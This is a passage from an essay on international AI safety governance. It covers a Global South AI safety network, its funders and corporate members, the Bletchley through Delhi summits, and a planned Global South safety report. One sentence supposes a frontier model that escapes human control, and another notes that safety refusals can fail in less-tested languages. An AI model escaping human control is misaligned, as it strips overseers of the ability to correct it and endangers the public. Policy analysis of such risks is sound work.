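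The other projects produce knowledge that other people then have to act on. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant told the launch audience that there was "no penalty of not being safe", and that companies would pay too little attention to safety until it affected their costs. Thigo also wanted to know how evaluations would ultimately matter to citizens. He summed up the problem as "governance is about power", and said that a handful of institutions should not decide which risks get measured.

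Thigo's standard is hard for the network itself to meet. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists 15 member organisations, including Derechos Digitales from Latin America, the Masakhane African Languages Hub and Malaysia's Khazanah Research Institute, but also Cognizant's AI lab. Aneja said that India's AI safety institute would join the steering committee. The Global Center names Google as its partner for a project to train African data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law against companies like Google. Britain and Canada fund the Center's largest projects.

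None of this shows that companies or governments have influenced the network's findings. Research costs money, and evaluators need access to models that only the companies can give them. But the 2023 communique called for "unambiguous independence" from industry, and a network with a corporate member does not fully meet that condition.

### Only two countries build the most advanced models

One objection to a wider agenda is that most governments have no frontier models to control. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* describes a joint statement from July 2026 in which two coalitions of Global South civil society groups said that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. Thigo made a similar point in Delhi when he said that the global north of AI was "two countries and a few companies".

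Both meant this as a complaint about concentrated power, but the same fact can support holding talks among fewer governments. If the danger is a model that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon, an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the companies that matter. Each additional government would slow the talks and probably make the text vaguer.

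This is a serious argument about limits on frontier models, but it does not justify the meetings that took place. Britain invited far more than two countries to Bletchley. The leaders' session in Seoul was small, yet it left out China, one of the two countries considered essential in this argument. Other countries may also have some leverage over frontier AI, as Abungu and colleagues argued.

The objection is much weaker for AI systems already in use. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can say whether a chatbot understands a pregnant woman in Malawi, which is the kind of question Aneja's network wants to study. She asked for the Global South to contribute to benchmarks, standards and risk assessments, not for every country to have a vote on when a company may release a model.

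### Wider summits in Paris and Delhi

The next two summits were a test of what a broader agenda would achieve. France and India co-chaired the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi a year later. At the network's launch, Quintin Chou-Lambert of the UN's technology office said the summits had grown from about 30 signatories in Seoul to more than 60 in Paris and over 100 participating countries in Delhi. The Delhi figure counts participants, so it is not quite comparable. According to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026), 88 countries signed the Delhi declaration.

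Research ICT Africa saw the Delhi agenda as a challenge to earlier, narrow ones because it treated AI as a way to promote development and close digital divides. Even so, the organization asked what 88 signatures would mean for governance led by the Global South.

Others thought the summits were giving safety less attention. Before the Delhi summit, Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, a group that organises international dialogue, told Transformer that he was "a bit worried" about a dilution of what Bletchley had started. Safety had been the sole focus at Bletchley, but it was now one theme among many, as the Delhi organisers had set up seven working groups on subjects that included skills and economic growth. Researchers who care more about present harms also complained. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* traced a shift from safety to "action" and then to "impact", and noted that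 the technology executives who attend these summits ignore other forums on AI governance.

Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, credited Delhi with a less Western-centric agenda. The organisers recorded 600,000 participants, but the summit still drew criticism for corporate capture and for physically excluding civil society. Moving the meeting to the Global South and including more people had not removed the companies' influence. Chinasa Okolo had also signed the Bletchley communique, which makes her one of the few people to have criticised both the narrow summit at Bletchley and the broad one in Delhi in print.

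Aneja's essay shows that she was among those who were disappointed. She dated Europe's decisive turn towards competitiveness to the Paris summit, and she wrote that people had lost privacy in the rush to "democratise" AI. One of the Indian organisers' stated goals was to democratise access to computing power, data and algorithms. An agenda can therefore include more of what governments in the Global South ask for and still neglect the people Aneja worries about. A state that wants cheap AI for its hospitals and police has reasons to avoid hard questions about how they use it.

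Frontier risk remained on the agenda in Delhi. Abhishek Singh, who helped lead the summit for the Indian government, told the launch audience that Bengio's report had identified the risks of frontier models and that governments now needed the technical tools to deal with them. He also described the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, in which leading developers promised to share data on how people use their models and to work on tests in many languages.

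These commitments deal with frontier companies but are not mainly about catastrophe. None is as strict as the Seoul promise to hold back systems that are too dangerous. Testing in more languages helps with severe risks as well as everyday ones, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developers have barely tested. Still, Singh said that the main goal was to spread the use of AI and that safety should accompany it.

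The two aims need not conflict. Before the Delhi summit, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argued in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that investment in safety helps emerging economies innovate and develop over the long term. Hospitals that have seen a tool fail on their patients will hesitate to buy the next one. But a finance minister could accept this argument and still not know how much to spend on safety when the same money could pay for computers or teachers.

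### The network since its launch

Thigo had suggested in Delhi that the network publish a Global South AI safety report with a broad definition of safety. In May 2026, Digital Futures Lab announced such a report on the network's behalf. The report will examine how people in the Global South build, use and maintain AI systems, and what dangers arise as they do so.

The researchers were still gathering evidence in October. Code Green (2026), in *Learning Circle*, invited people who study AI's environmental effects in Africa, Asia and Latin America to a closed online session on 21 October that would contribute to the report. The organisers wanted local evidence on pollution from mining, data centres' use of electricity and groundwater, and discarded hardware, much of which ends up in Asia and Africa. They described these effects as a side of AI safety that gets far less attention.

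This broad definition brings in people whom the first summits left out, such as a farmer whose well runs dry near a data centre. It also opens the network to the objection Miailhe raised about Delhi, since a small group of organisations can study only so many problems well. At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, one of the founding partners, wanted the network to coordinate its work with similar ones starting in Africa, in China and at the United Nations, instead of competing with them for the same funders.
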